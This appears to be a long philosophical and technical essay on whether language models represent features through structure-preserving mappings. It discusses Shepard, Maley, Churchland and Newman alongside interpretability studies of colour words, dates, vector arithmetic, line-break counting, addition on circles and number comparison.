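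Such inputs can show which candidate a vehicle correlates with, but not whether the network uses that correlation, so the researcher also has to intervene. Williams proposes two changes to a layer's states. One brings the relations among the states closer to the facts, such as which city is the capital of which country, and the other brings those relations closer to the statistics of the words. If the first change improves the model's performance more, the model probably relies on the correspondence with the facts. The researcher has to judge performance by what the model was trained to do, which is to produce likely text after pre-training alone and to give true answers after training on human ratings.

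Chen and colleagues (2023) ran part of this experiment. They trained probes to predict a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed the activations towards or away from the values the probes associated with the city's true location. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and pushing them closer helped slightly. Williams points out two limitations. Both models had only been pre-trained, so by his standard Chen and colleagues should have measured whether the answers were likely instead of whether they were true. They also did not make a comparable change to the correspondence with word statistics, so the experiment cannot show whether the models exploit that correspondence or the one with location.

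Even a complete experiment can leave disagreement about what a unit represents. Suppose a network has learned to name colours from pictures of red squares and blue circles, and one unit determines its answer. When the network receives a red circle, the unit takes the value it has for blue circles, and the network answers "blue". Setting the unit to its value for red squares changes the answer to "red". The unit therefore responds to shape, and the network uses it to name colours. On one description, the unit correctly represents a circle, and the network then gives the wrong colour. On another, closer to Shea's treatment of the frog, the unit misrepresents the colour, because training reinforced the unit's effect on the output for producing the right colour name.

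Both descriptions fit everything the network does on this task, but a second task could favour one of them. If the network also learned to name shapes, and used the same unit for that, "circle" would help explain its answers on both tasks. This is a practical reason to look beyond a single task, as Yetman does.

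## Similarity and order among the values of a feature

To represent that orange is more like red than like blue, a network needs something that stands for the relations among colours as well as something that stands for each colour. The obvious candidates are relations among the states that represent the colours. The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed in 1970 that relations among mental states correspond in this way to relations among the things they represent. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (Cowley, Lau and colleagues, 2026) repeats their example of a square, whose mental state need not be square but should be closer to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a flash of green.

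Shepard and Chipman called this a *second-order isomorphism*, in which only the relations among the states resemble the relations among the things they represent. In a first-order isomorphism, each state would itself resemble the thing it represents. A second-order isomorphism is therefore a structural correspondence in which the relation on both sides is similarity.

### Mappings that preserve structure

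The philosopher Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, uses a thermometer to explain what it takes to preserve structure. Its column of liquid rises in steps of one centimetre from 0 to 100, one for each degree Celsius. Let $f$ be the mapping that assigns a height to each temperature. It is a *homomorphism* because it preserves the order of the temperatures:

$$t_1 \le t_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(t_1) \le f(t_2).$$

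An *isomorphism* must also pair the items one to one, with none left over on either side. The thermometer cannot meet this condition because it has only 101 heights for infinitely many temperatures. It gives the same height for 20.2 °C and 20.4 °C, for example. This only means that its resolution is limited, so Maley considers isomorphism too strong a requirement.

Mallory had defined structural representation by a partial isomorphism, which pairs items one to one but may leave some out. He now agrees with Maley that homomorphism is preferable, because isomorphism rules out redundancy, where two vehicles have the same content. Maley maps things to vehicles, so the same height can represent several temperatures, whereas Mallory maps vehicles to things, so several vehicles can represent the same thing. Language models require Mallory's direction, because different prompts almost surely put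 a model into different states, and a great many of those states would have to represent the same colour.

A mapping can preserve order without preserving similarity. Stine and Deitrick (2025), in *The Differential Meaning of Models*, consider a thermometer in a room that is first cold, then cool, then hot. Its three readings should rise in that order, and the first two should be closer together than the last two. Readings of 1, 9 and 10 would rise in the right order, but the first two would be farther apart than the last two.

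### Comparing two sets of distances

*Representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience, measures how well two sets of similarities match. Suppose a layer produces the vectors (1, 7) for a red square, (4, 7) for an orange one, (4, 11) for a yellow one and (1, 1) for a blue one. Suppose also that people have rated how different each pair of colours looks on a scale from 0 to 10. A researcher can compare the two in four steps:

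1. Measure the distance between every pair of vectors, and list the rated difference for the same pairs.
2. Rank the pairs in each list from most to least alike.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of ranks.
4. Reassign the vectors to the colours at random many times, repeat the calculation, and check how often the correlation is as high as the real one.

For these invented numbers, the first two steps give:

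| Pair | Rated difference (rank) | Distance between vectors (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Red–orange | 2 (1) | 3.0 (1) |
| Orange–yellow | 3 (2) | 4.0 (2) |
| Red–yellow | 5 (3) | 5.0 (3) |
| Red–blue | 7 (4) | 6.0 (4) |
| Yellow–blue | 8 (5) | 10.4 (6) |
| Orange–blue | 9 (6) | 6.7 (5) |

Spearman's rank correlation for $n$ pairs without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Only the last two pairs change places, so $\rho$ is 1 − 12/210, or about 0.94. There are 24 ways to assign four vectors to four colours. Their correlations average exactly zero, and only the true assignment reaches 0.94, so the probability of doing this well by chance is 1/24, or about 0.04. With four items it could not be any lower, however closely the distances matched.

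The result depends on how the researcher measures distance, but not on which units carry the colours, because rotating the layer's space leaves every distance unchanged. Many studies use *cosine similarity*, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the invented layer from earlier sections, the red square, (3, 1), is closer in straight-line distance to the blue square, (1, 3), than to the red circle, (6, 4). But its cosine similarity is 0.60 with the blue square and 0.96 with the red circle. There is therefore no answer to which two pictures are more alike in the layer until someone specifies a measure. Stine and Deitrick compare the choice of measure to the choices a photographer makes when developing a film.

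### Colour words

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, applied the method to colour words in the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used data from a study in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples, and kept the 18 most common names. They located each name in CIELAB, a space with dimensions for lightness, red against green and blue against yellow, in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. To do this, they averaged the positions of the samples that people had given that name. To get a vector for each name, they averaged a model's states over sentences such as "the skirt is red", with the same objects and sentence patterns for every colour.

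Abdou and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$. Over every two pairs of colours, $\tau$ is the share that the two lists rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. It was 0.24 in BERT's best layer and averaged 0.19 across layers. For ELECTRA, the best layer reached 0.23 and the average was 0.16. When the researchers shuffled the colours' locations, no correlation was significant.

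The correspondence was real but weak. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.24 means that the model and the colour space gave the same order in about 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The agreement came mainly from broad groups of colours. Violet, for example, was close to purple and lavender and far from olive and black. Within a group, the models did not consistently get the order right.

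Simple word statistics capture much of this structure. FastText, which gives each word one fixed vector based on the words around it, reached 0.23, about the same as BERT's best layer. Counts of how often words occur near each other reached 0.17. This fits the suspicion from the previous section that the match with the colours is only a side effect. Abdou and colleagues also found that words common in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", matched the colour space less well. Words that occurred more often in statements like "the banana is yellow" did not match it any better.

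The largest version of BERT did better than the smaller ones, so newer and much larger models may match the colour space more closely.

### Distances along a curve

Straight-line distances can mislead if a layer's states lie along a curve. Suppose four equally spaced values have states equally spaced around a half circle of radius 1. The straight-line distances from the first state to the others are 1, 1.73 and 2, so the last two values would appear close together. Adding up the steps from each state to the next gives 1, 2 and 3, which matches the equal spacing of the values.

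Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, proved when adding up steps works. They treat the possible values of a feature as a set with a distance $d$ between any two of them, such as the number of years between two dates. They assume that each value has its own state, that this state has length 1, and that it changes continuously with the value. They also assume that for nearby values the cosine similarity of the states depends only on the distance between the values, through some smooth function $g$:

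$$\cos(v, v') = g(d^2), \qquad g'(0) < 0.$$

The squared distance between two states of length 1 is 2 − 2cos(v, v′). Since any state has a cosine similarity of 1 with itself, $g(0) = 1$, and for a small $d$ the similarity is about $1 + g'(0)d^2$. The distance between the two states is then about

$$\sqrt{-2g'(0)}\; d.$$

The square root is the same everywhere on the curve, so the length of a path along the curve is proportional to the length of the matching path through the values. The theorem holds regardless of the cosine similarity between distant values, which may be hard to interpret.

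Modell and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small's states for the years 1900 to 1999. They extracted the part of each state that concerned the year using a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks activation vectors into components of which only a few are active at once. They then linked each state to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest routes between states along these links. The years came out in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

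The distances did not match the number of years, however, because recent years were further apart. They matched much better, with a correlation of 0.99, when Modell and colleagues placed each year at $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year of GPT-2's release. On this scale, 1990 and 1999 are almost five times as far apart as 1900 and 1909. Since Modell and colleagues chose the scale after the simpler one failed, the close fit needs confirmation on other models. But the experiment shows why order and distance need separate tests, because a test of order alone would not have distinguished an evenly spaced timeline from one that stretches out recent years.

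They also examined an OpenAI model that turns whole texts into vectors. Distances between dates fitted a yearly cycle well, with a correlation of 0.97, but distances between colours fitted a wheel of hues only weakly. They got these results after reducing the vectors from 3,072 dimensions to the few along which they varied most. The discarded dimensions often had clear structure too, so the calendar and the colour wheel probably account for only part of what makes two of the model's vectors similar.

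### Water words and temperatures

Cowley and colleagues compared how gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, represents 18 water words or phrases, such as "ice", "steam" and "boiling water", with how it represents temperatures in degrees. To get a vector for each concept, they averaged the model's activations on texts that expressed it and subtracted the average on texts that did not. The texts about water contained no numerical temperatures, and the texts about temperatures contained no water words.

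Cowley and colleagues then subtracted one concept's vector from another's and called the result a *move*. The move from icy water to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. Subtraction removes what the two concepts share, such as being about water, and leaves their differences. They measured the cosine distance between every pair of moves within each set, for 49 moves in all, and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists of distances.

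In layer 10, the correlation was 0.62. Randomly reassigning the temperatures to the water words lowered the average correlation to 0.31, and only 5% of the reassignments gave a correlation above 0.41. The result was similar with temperatures in Fahrenheit, at every layer tested, and in two models with 32 billion parameters.

The baseline is well above zero because moves can share an endpoint. Suppose the vectors for ice, slush and steam have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The moves from ice to steam and from slush to steam then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both contain the vector for steam. Two moves with no endpoint in common would have a similarity of 0 if all four vectors were at right angles. Shuffling might match "steam" with 8 °C instead of 105 °C, but the counterparts of the two moves would still share an endpoint and so would still tend to be similar.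 The correlation therefore stays positive however the temperatures are assigned to words.

The evidence for a correspondence is therefore the gap between 0.62 and the baseline. Cowley and colleagues also compared the concepts' vectors directly, without forming moves. In that comparison the baseline was centred on zero, and the correlation for Celsius in layer 10 was 0.33, which would be unlikely to arise by chance ($p$ = 0.0026).

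A shared direction for temperature does not explain the result. The moves from colder to warmer water words were almost at right angles to the corresponding Celsius moves, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.07. Even within each set, the moves were weakly aligned, with an average similarity of 0.16 for water and 0.24 for Celsius. A linear probe trained to read temperature from numerals would therefore probably fail on water words, although the relations within the two sets are partly the same.

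There are two reasons for caution. First, many of the Celsius vectors may represent their temperatures poorly. When Cowley and colleagues added these vectors to the model's activations, only 40% of those from layer 10 scored above 0.5 out of 2 on a measure of whether the model then produced fluent, relevant text about the concept. However, the correlation remained significant after they removed the water words whose own vector or matching temperature vector did worst. Second, the study compared the model's states only with each other. It found that the states for water words are arranged somewhat like the states for temperatures, but showing that either arrangement matches the temperatures themselves would take further evidence.

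### Metaphors and professions

The same method can test for analogies. Cowley and colleagues chose three common metaphors and listed matching concepts for each:

- For arguments as war, they matched "attack" with "criticise" and "surrender" with "concede".
- For ideas as food, they matched "digest" with "comprehend" and "stale" with "unoriginal".
- For importance as size, they matched "tiny" with "negligible" and "colossal" with "momentous".

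Cowley and colleagues took each vector from texts that used the word literally, so the texts themselves did not contain the comparison. In gemma-2-2b-it, all three metaphors beat the shuffled baseline at all four layers tested. But the result for ideas and food was fragile. In layer 10, it was no longer significant after they removed one pair, "swallow" and "accept". The result was also marginal in the two larger models.

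Doctors, patients and clinics are related in much the same way as lawyers, clients and law firms. Cowley and colleagues matched six such roles across five professions, but only 2 of the 10 pairs of professions beat their baselines in layer 10. The raw correlations were between 0.77 and 0.92, and would have looked like the strongest evidence in the study without the baselines. Medicine and law, for example, reached 0.84, well above the 0.62 for water and temperature, but shuffling the roles gave a correlation at least as high about 15% of the time.

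Cowley and colleagues suggest that the professions' vectors were already too similar to one another, so other shared structure obscured the analogy. That could be right, but they also allow that the model may treat professions differently from the other pairs. The test is also weak because there are only 720 ways to reassign six roles.

### Comparing networks with different dimensions

The philosopher Paul Churchland gave similarity a larger role. In his *state-space semantics*, an activation vector gets its content from its position in a network's activation space. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, traces how the view changed. In Churchland's early examples, each axis stood for one property, such as the amount of light in one range of wavelengths. Two vectors had the same content if they had the same value on every axis.

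Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in the 1990s that content cannot be compared across networks if it is defined by position in a network's activation space. Two people can have the same thought even though their brains differ in the number of neurons and the connections between them. If one network has 3 hidden units and another has 40, no position in the first network's space is also a position in the second's. Even if the networks had equal numbers of units, someone would have to find out what each axis stood for before matching the axes.

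Churchland replied in 1998 that what matters is how far apart the points are. He drew on work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who trained different networks to recognise the same five colours. They compared the distances between points in one network with those between the corresponding points in another. A distance is a single number however many units a layer has, so the comparison works for layers of different sizes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, networks with different structures developed strongly similar patterns when trained on the same task.

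How consistently networks arrange the values of a feature seems to depend on the task. Townsend trained many small networks and found that those trained on colour developed consistent structures that matched people's judgements of colour. Networks trained to recognise faces arranged their categories in varying ways, which did not always reflect how similar the faces look to people.

Fodor and Lepore also objected that a theory of meaning has to explain what a state refers to, and that similarity alone may not determine this. Comparing distances does not answer that objection. Modell and colleagues found, for example, that the colours and the dates each lay roughly around a loop. If only its shape mattered, such a loop could stand for either hues or days of the year, and nothing would determine which point stood for red.

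Francisco Calvo Garzón added in 2003 that people know different things about the same subject. Two people's states for "grandmother" would differ greatly, because their grandmothers have different names, ages and characters. If everything a person knows affects the distances, it is hard to see how any two people could share a concept. This is a problem for Churchland's theory, which was meant to cover concepts in general. It is less severe for a claim about one feature in a few networks, because a researcher can hold much of the other information constant, as Abdou and colleagues did with their sentence patterns.

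Stine and Deitrick still defend a version of the idea for computational models of language. They define the meaning of a set of symbols in such a model as the pattern of distances among the symbols, regardless of their coordinates. Unlike Churchland's theory, this is a stipulated definition, so the objection about reference does not refute it. The definition also does not establish that the models represent anything outside language.

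### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's view that science can reveal only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members can have any structure if we can choose the relation freely. So if we know only that some relation with a certain structure exists among things, we know almost nothing about them except how many there are.

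The same argument applies to vehicles. One can pair a network's states for red, orange, yellow and blue with four cities in any way, then define a relation that holds between two states exactly when the first state's city is further north than the second's. This relation exists, since it is just a list of pairs of states, though it may have nothing to do with how the network works. It mirrors "further north than" perfectly. Maley constructs a similar case by scrambling a thermometer so that 0 °C gives a height of 12 cm, 1 °C gives 44 cm and 2 °C gives 5 cm. The heights no longer rise with the temperature, but the mapping is a homomorphism under a new ordering that puts 12 before 44 and 44 before 5.

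Representation requires more than a structure-preserving mapping. If such a mapping were enough, the four colour states would represent the cities, and almost any system with several states would represent almost anything.

The experiments are not trivial despite this objection, because Cowley and colleagues fixed the relation (cosine distance between moves) and the pairing of concepts before comparing that pairing with random ones. The chosen pairing was not guaranteed to do better than random ones, and for most of the professions it did not. But a researcher who tries several layers, distance measures and scales, and reports the best match, has some of the freedom that makes Newman's mappings easy to find.

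Even when the relation is restricted to ordinary distance, some correspondences arise too easily. A wide layer with random weights tends to keep similar inputs close together and different ones apart. If it received pictures of increasing brightness, its states would probably follow the same order even before training. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this problem, because the true order would still fit the states better than the shuffled ones. An untrained copy of the network would be a better control, as it is for probes.

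Correspondence also holds in both directions, unlike most representation. If the states for water words correspond to the states for temperatures, the reverse is also true, but this gives no reason to think that either set represents the other. Ghins, who defends a structural account, argues in *The structural view of representation* that successful representation requires an isomorphism or homomorphism but that this is not sufficient. He describes representation as an action that also involves a user, a context and a target. In a network, the closest thing to a user is the computation in later layers, which may or may not depend on the distances a researcher has measured.

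## Whether computation uses the geometry

Williams, drawing on Shea, splits the question of whether a network exploits a structural correspondence into two parts. A network has *causal sensitivity* to a relation between its states if later processing responds to that relation. The relation has *success relevance* if the network's performance depends on how closely it matches its target.

Shea uses the colour of neurons as an example of a relation that fails on causal sensitivity. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in hue, and these differences happen to match the differences in age among that person's friends. The hues do not represent the ages, because no process in the brain responds to differences in hue. Williams's example of a relation without success relevance is a frog whose neural states happen to lie at distances that match those among asteroids in a distant galaxy.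 Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its neural states, their match with the asteroids does not help explain how the frog catches flies.

Changing a state and observing the output does not establish whether a network responds to relations between states. Williams notes that Meng and colleagues (2022) traced the effects of changing particular activations but did not investigate sensitivity to relations between them. The effects of a state are hard to separate from the effects of its relations to other states, because moving one state away from another also changes the state that moves.

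A computation can depend on how a network's states are arranged, even if only one of them occurs in each run. Suppose a unit takes the values 1, 2 and 3 for small, medium and large squares, and the network finds the next size up by adding 1. If the values were 1, 3 and 2 instead, adding 1 to the value for "small" would give the value for "large". The network never compares two sizes, but its method works only because the values are in order and evenly spaced.

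### The need for an operation

Mallory requires that some operation in the network act on a relation. This requirement is close to causal sensitivity and rules out the hues for the same reason. He contrasts attention heads, whose dot products meet the requirement, with recurrent networks. A recurrent network compresses what it has processed into one hidden state and, he argues, has no operation for computing relations between the vectors it receives.

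The general requirement is reasonable, but the contrast with recurrent networks seems too sharp. If a hidden state stores two numbers along different directions, a unit with weights of 1 and −1 on them can compute their difference. Any network that keeps the two numbers separate in one state, including a recurrent one, could do this without a dot product between tokens. Researchers therefore need to check, for each computation, whether attention or another component performs it.

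### Adding a vector to get a capital

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that simple arithmetic on word vectors can complete analogies. Subtracting the vector for "France" from the one for "Paris" and adding the one for "Italy" gives a vector close to "Rome". This shows that the vectors have a regular arrangement, but because the researchers did the arithmetic, it doesn't show that the network uses that arrangement in its own computation.

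Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for cases where language models do such arithmetic themselves. One prompt gave Paris as the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the model added a vector to its state that changed its intermediate answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When Merullo and colleagues added the same vector during runs on other prompts, a state that would have led to "China" led to "Beijing" instead, and one that would have led to "Somalia" led to "Mogadishu".

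According to Williams, the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it moved the right capital up the ranking of possible next tokens without making it the answer. It failed less often for some other relations, such as turning a verb into its past tense. The results are early evidence that the models find capitals partly by adding a vector, but the failures suggest that this is not the whole mechanism.

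Williams speculates that a model might calculate the offset from "France" to "Paris" and apply it to "Poland". He suggests that attention could bring the first two vectors together and an MLP could then calculate the offset. A simpler mechanism could also explain the experiment's result, in which the model learned one fixed vector in training and adds it whenever a prompt calls for a capital. The model would then depend on the arrangement in the same way as the network that adds 1 to find the next size, without calculating any offset during the run.

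*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a vector for the country–capital relation also works in ordinary text. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, continued a sentence about what to visit in Italy with "the city of Florence". With the vector added, it continued the same sentence with "Rome".

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, suspected that arithmetic on a model's states often fails because the states also carry irrelevant information, such as spelling. They combined the weights of 80 attention heads in Llama-2-7b that copy the meanings of words, and used the result to filter the states. With the filter, Athens − Greece + China had Beijing as its nearest neighbour, and such analogies succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the unfiltered states. This arithmetic cannot work for some relations,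 such as opposites, because the step from "possible" to "impossible" would have to equal the step back, which is true only if the two words have the same vector.

The filter comes from the model's own weights, so the regular arrangement exists in information that the model moves around. But the researchers did the arithmetic and looked for the nearest word themselves, so the result does not show that the model performs the same steps. The website for *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* suggests that these offsets may be the vectors that Merullo and colleagues found, which an intervention could test.

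### Judging the space left in a line

Many texts break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next token in such a text, a model has to determine whether the next word still fits on the line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, does this. In one example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs 10 characters with its space and full stop, so the model should predict a line break.

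Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's states for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a researcher relying only on the probe might have concluded that the counts lay along a straight line.

The model represents the width of earlier lines along a similar curve, at the tokens that mark line breaks. Certain attention heads compare the two. Each computes a query from the current count and a key from the line width, and in doing so rotates one curve relative to the other. A simplified version with circles instead of twisting curves shows why this works. Let a count $n$ lie at angle $\omega n$ on a circle of radius 1 and a width $w$ at angle $\omega w$, and let the head rotate the count by a further $\omega c$. The dot product is then

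$$q_n \cdot k_w = \cos\big(\omega(w - n - c)\big).$$

On a large enough circle, this is highest when exactly $c$ characters remain, whatever the width of the line. Before the head transformed them, the model's vectors for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity was close to 1 when the count was slightly below the width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

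A curve through several dimensions avoids two problems that would arise if each quantity had only one dimension. With one dimension each, the dot product would just multiply the count by the width. A count of 42 would give 2,100 with a width of 50 and 4,200 with a width of 100, so the result would be larger where more space remained, and no particular value would show that the line was about to end. Gurnee and colleagues add that 150 positions in one dimension would either lie too close together to distinguish or require some states to be far larger than others.

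The model uses several heads with different offsets because a single head's output can be nearly the same at two distances. The output of one head, for example, barely differs between 5 and 17 remaining characters. The sum of the heads' outputs separates all the distances that matter.

Interventions support this account. Removing the six dimensions that encode the count hurt the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average state for the true count with the average state for another count changed whether the model started a new line before "aluminum".

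This is strong evidence for causal sensitivity, since the heads respond to the relation between two states in the same run. Success relevance is also easier to establish than for colours or capitals, because line breaks and character counts are facts about text, and pre-training rewards a model for predicting where the breaks fall. But substituting a different count does not change the shape of the curve, so the evidence that the shape matters comes mainly from the heads' weights.

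The last step of the same task uses a much straighter arrangement. Late in the model, the vectors for the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, with only moderate curvature. A flat boundary separates the sums of these two vectors for which the word fits from those for which it does not.

### Adding numbers on circles

Attention does less of the work in addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They modelled the state for a number $a$ as a combination of a straight line and four circles:

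$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}.$$

The matrix $C$ maps these nine values into the model's activation space. The periods $T_1$ to $T_4$, after which the circles repeat, are 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a single circle forms a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole arrangement a generalised helix.

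"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models it studies, which represent numbers by their positions on several circles and a line, add numbers by adding angles, like turning the hand of a clock. On the circle that repeats every 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 6 is at 216. The angles sum to 468 degrees, which is 108 after subtracting a full turn. This is the position of 3, the last digit of 13. The other circles and the line help determine the rest of the answer.

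To test whether the models use this arrangement, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the real states with states computed from the formula. They inserted the state for a number $a$ into a run on a different sum and measured how much the score for the answer with $a$ rose. In GPT-J, the real state raised it by up to 8.34 and the state from the formula by up to 7.21. A state rebuilt from the nine dimensions along which the real states varied most raised it by 6.13, and one from a polynomial, which gives a smooth curve without circles, raised it by 3.09. The formula had no such effect when they fitted it to numbers in a shuffled order, so it is not flexible enough to fit just anything.

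When GPT-J adds two numbers, attention heads mostly move the states for the numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the state for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. At most a few of the important heads help build the sum. In this case, the operation that Mallory requires happens mainly in MLPs acting on a shared state.

Exactly how they carry it out is unknown. Adding two angles $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ is possible with the identity

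$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,$$

but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the model. Their evidence is good that the circles carry the numbers into the calculation and the sum out of it, and weaker on what happens in between. They also found that the state for the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

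### A circle of months that addition does not use

Language models also arrange the months of the year around a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B computes the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, rather than by moving halfway round the circle. Later layers then convert 14 to February.

They showed this by swapping states between tasks at the last token. When they moved the relevant part of the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved it from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Month questions whose answer was March gave 3 or 15, depending on whether the month's number and the months added to it summed to 3 or 15. A circle of 12 months would put 3 and 15 at the same point, so the states at this stage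 could not have been positions on it.

The swaps also help explain some of the model's mistakes. On month questions the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", moving the state into an addition problem produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases the model had probably added correctly and then failed to convert the sum (30 in this example) into a month.

Feucht and colleagues found the circle of months at the token that names the month, in every layer range they examined. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the information about the answer was already there after layer 18. They looked for circles only among the five dimensions along which the states varied most, so their failure to find one in layer 18 is not conclusive by itself and is weaker evidence than the swaps.

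The addition still uses circles, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers rather than every 12 months. A group of 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons, computes the sums for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. The researchers changed the answers on all four tasks by pushing the states along these circles towards another sum, but they had to make the push ten times its normal size. They conclude that pushing along these circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

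### Comparing two numbers along straight lines

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) examined a task that could in principle use the same curved arrangement of numbers. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, for the larger of two numbers. Its states for numbers lie along a curve, but Hindupur and colleagues found that the comparison relies mostly on one straight direction for each number. Calling the numbers $y_1$ and $y_2$, in the order in which they appear, the computation runs as follows:

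1. In layer 13, the state at $y_1$ carries the size of that number along a direction $u$.
2. In layer 14, an attention head copies this information to the position of $y_2$. The head attends to $y_1$ regardless of its value, so it does no comparing. The size of $y_1$ now lies along a new direction, $v_1$.
3. The state at $y_2$ already carries the size of $y_2$ along a direction $v_2$. The residual stream adds the two.
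4. Six neurons in the MLP of layer 14 respond to particular ranges of the two numbers, or compare the numbers within a limited range.
5. Six neurons in the MLP of layer 15 combine these local results. Their activations are positive when $y_2$ is larger and negative when $y_1$ is larger, across the whole range.
6. These neurons write the result along a single direction in the residual stream, which indicates whether the larger number came first or second. Later layers use this to produce the answer.

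The sum in the third step is

$$x = v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2),$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ give how far along its direction each number lies. The functions need not be straight lines themselves. Hindupur and colleagues summarise them with logarithms, which put large numbers closer together than small ones. This does no harm to a comparison, because a logarithm preserves order. If both functions were logarithms to base 10, the pair (60, 10) would have the coordinates 1.78 and 1, and the pair (10, 60) would have them the other way round. A straight boundary in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ would separate the cases where $y_1$ is larger from those where $y_2$ is.

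The two directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.08, so the two numbers remain distinguishable in their sum. A single linear readout could compare the numbers from the plane, but the model compares them in two stages, using neurons that each cover part of the range. Patching the plane had a much smaller effect when the activations of the 12 neurons were held fixed, so much of the effect passes through them.

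### Why the patched model answers 3

Suppose the source run compares 60 and 10, and the base run compares 3 and 10. The model would normally answer 10 in the base run. If a researcher replaces the component along $u$ of the state for 3 with that of the state for 60, the answer becomes 3.

This makes sense if the comparison produces the position of the larger number rather than the number itself. The patch gives the neurons a large value for $y_1$ and a small one for $y_2$, so they signal that the first number is larger. Later layers then output the first number in the prompt. That number is still 3, because the patch changed the size used in the comparison and not the prompt, where the model gets its answer. If the patched direction had carried the answer itself, the model would have output 60.

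The result also makes it easy to count successes. A patch that did nothing would leave the answer at 10 and score 0%, unlike the colour swaps in the earlier example, where doing nothing scored 50%. Hindupur and colleagues ran the experiment on 400 pairs of two-digit numbers. The table gives how often the first digit of the answer was the one they predicted, depending on which number differed between the source and the base:

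| Part of the state replaced | $y_1$ differs | $y_2$ differs |
|---|---|---|
| Direction $u$, at $y_1$ | 94% | not tested |
| Direction $v_1$, in the copying head's output | 46% | 0% |
| Direction $v_2$, at $y_2$ | 0% | 79% |
| Plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$, before layer 14's MLP | 81% | 95% |
| Whole state at $y_2$ after layer 14 | 83% | 99% |
| Answer direction, after layer 15 | 100% | 66% |

The account predicts the zeros, since swapping the size of a number that is the same in both runs should change nothing. The plane does almost as well as the whole 3,584-dimensional state, so little else at that point seems to affect which number the model picks.

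Replacing the whole state can also mix digits from the source and the base in the answer. When the source was (55, 70) and the base was (55, 33), replacing the whole state at $y_2$ made the model answer 30. It selected the second number but combined the first digit of 33 with the last digit of 70. Patching only along $v_2$ changes the size and mostly leaves the digits as they were.

The 94% for $u$ needs more caution because replacing the whole state at the same place gave the predicted first digit only 7% of the time. A direction that works far better than the whole state could be a sign of a dormant pathway, and Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that their search can find shortcuts. A dormant pathway could also explain why they found nearly the same direction when they repeated the search from another starting point. The later steps provide better support. The researchers identified the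 head that copies the information, obtained $v_2$ without searching for an effect on the output, and found that the plane did no better than the whole state.

The experiment provides evidence of both causal sensitivity and success relevance. When Hindupur and colleagues moved the state around the plane, the model's answers changed roughly at the boundary between $y_1 > y_2$ and $y_1 < y_2$. The patch from 60 to 3 breaks the match between the order of the states and the order of the numbers, and the model then answers incorrectly. The comparison relies on order, so the result is not evidence that the model uses the distances between numbers.

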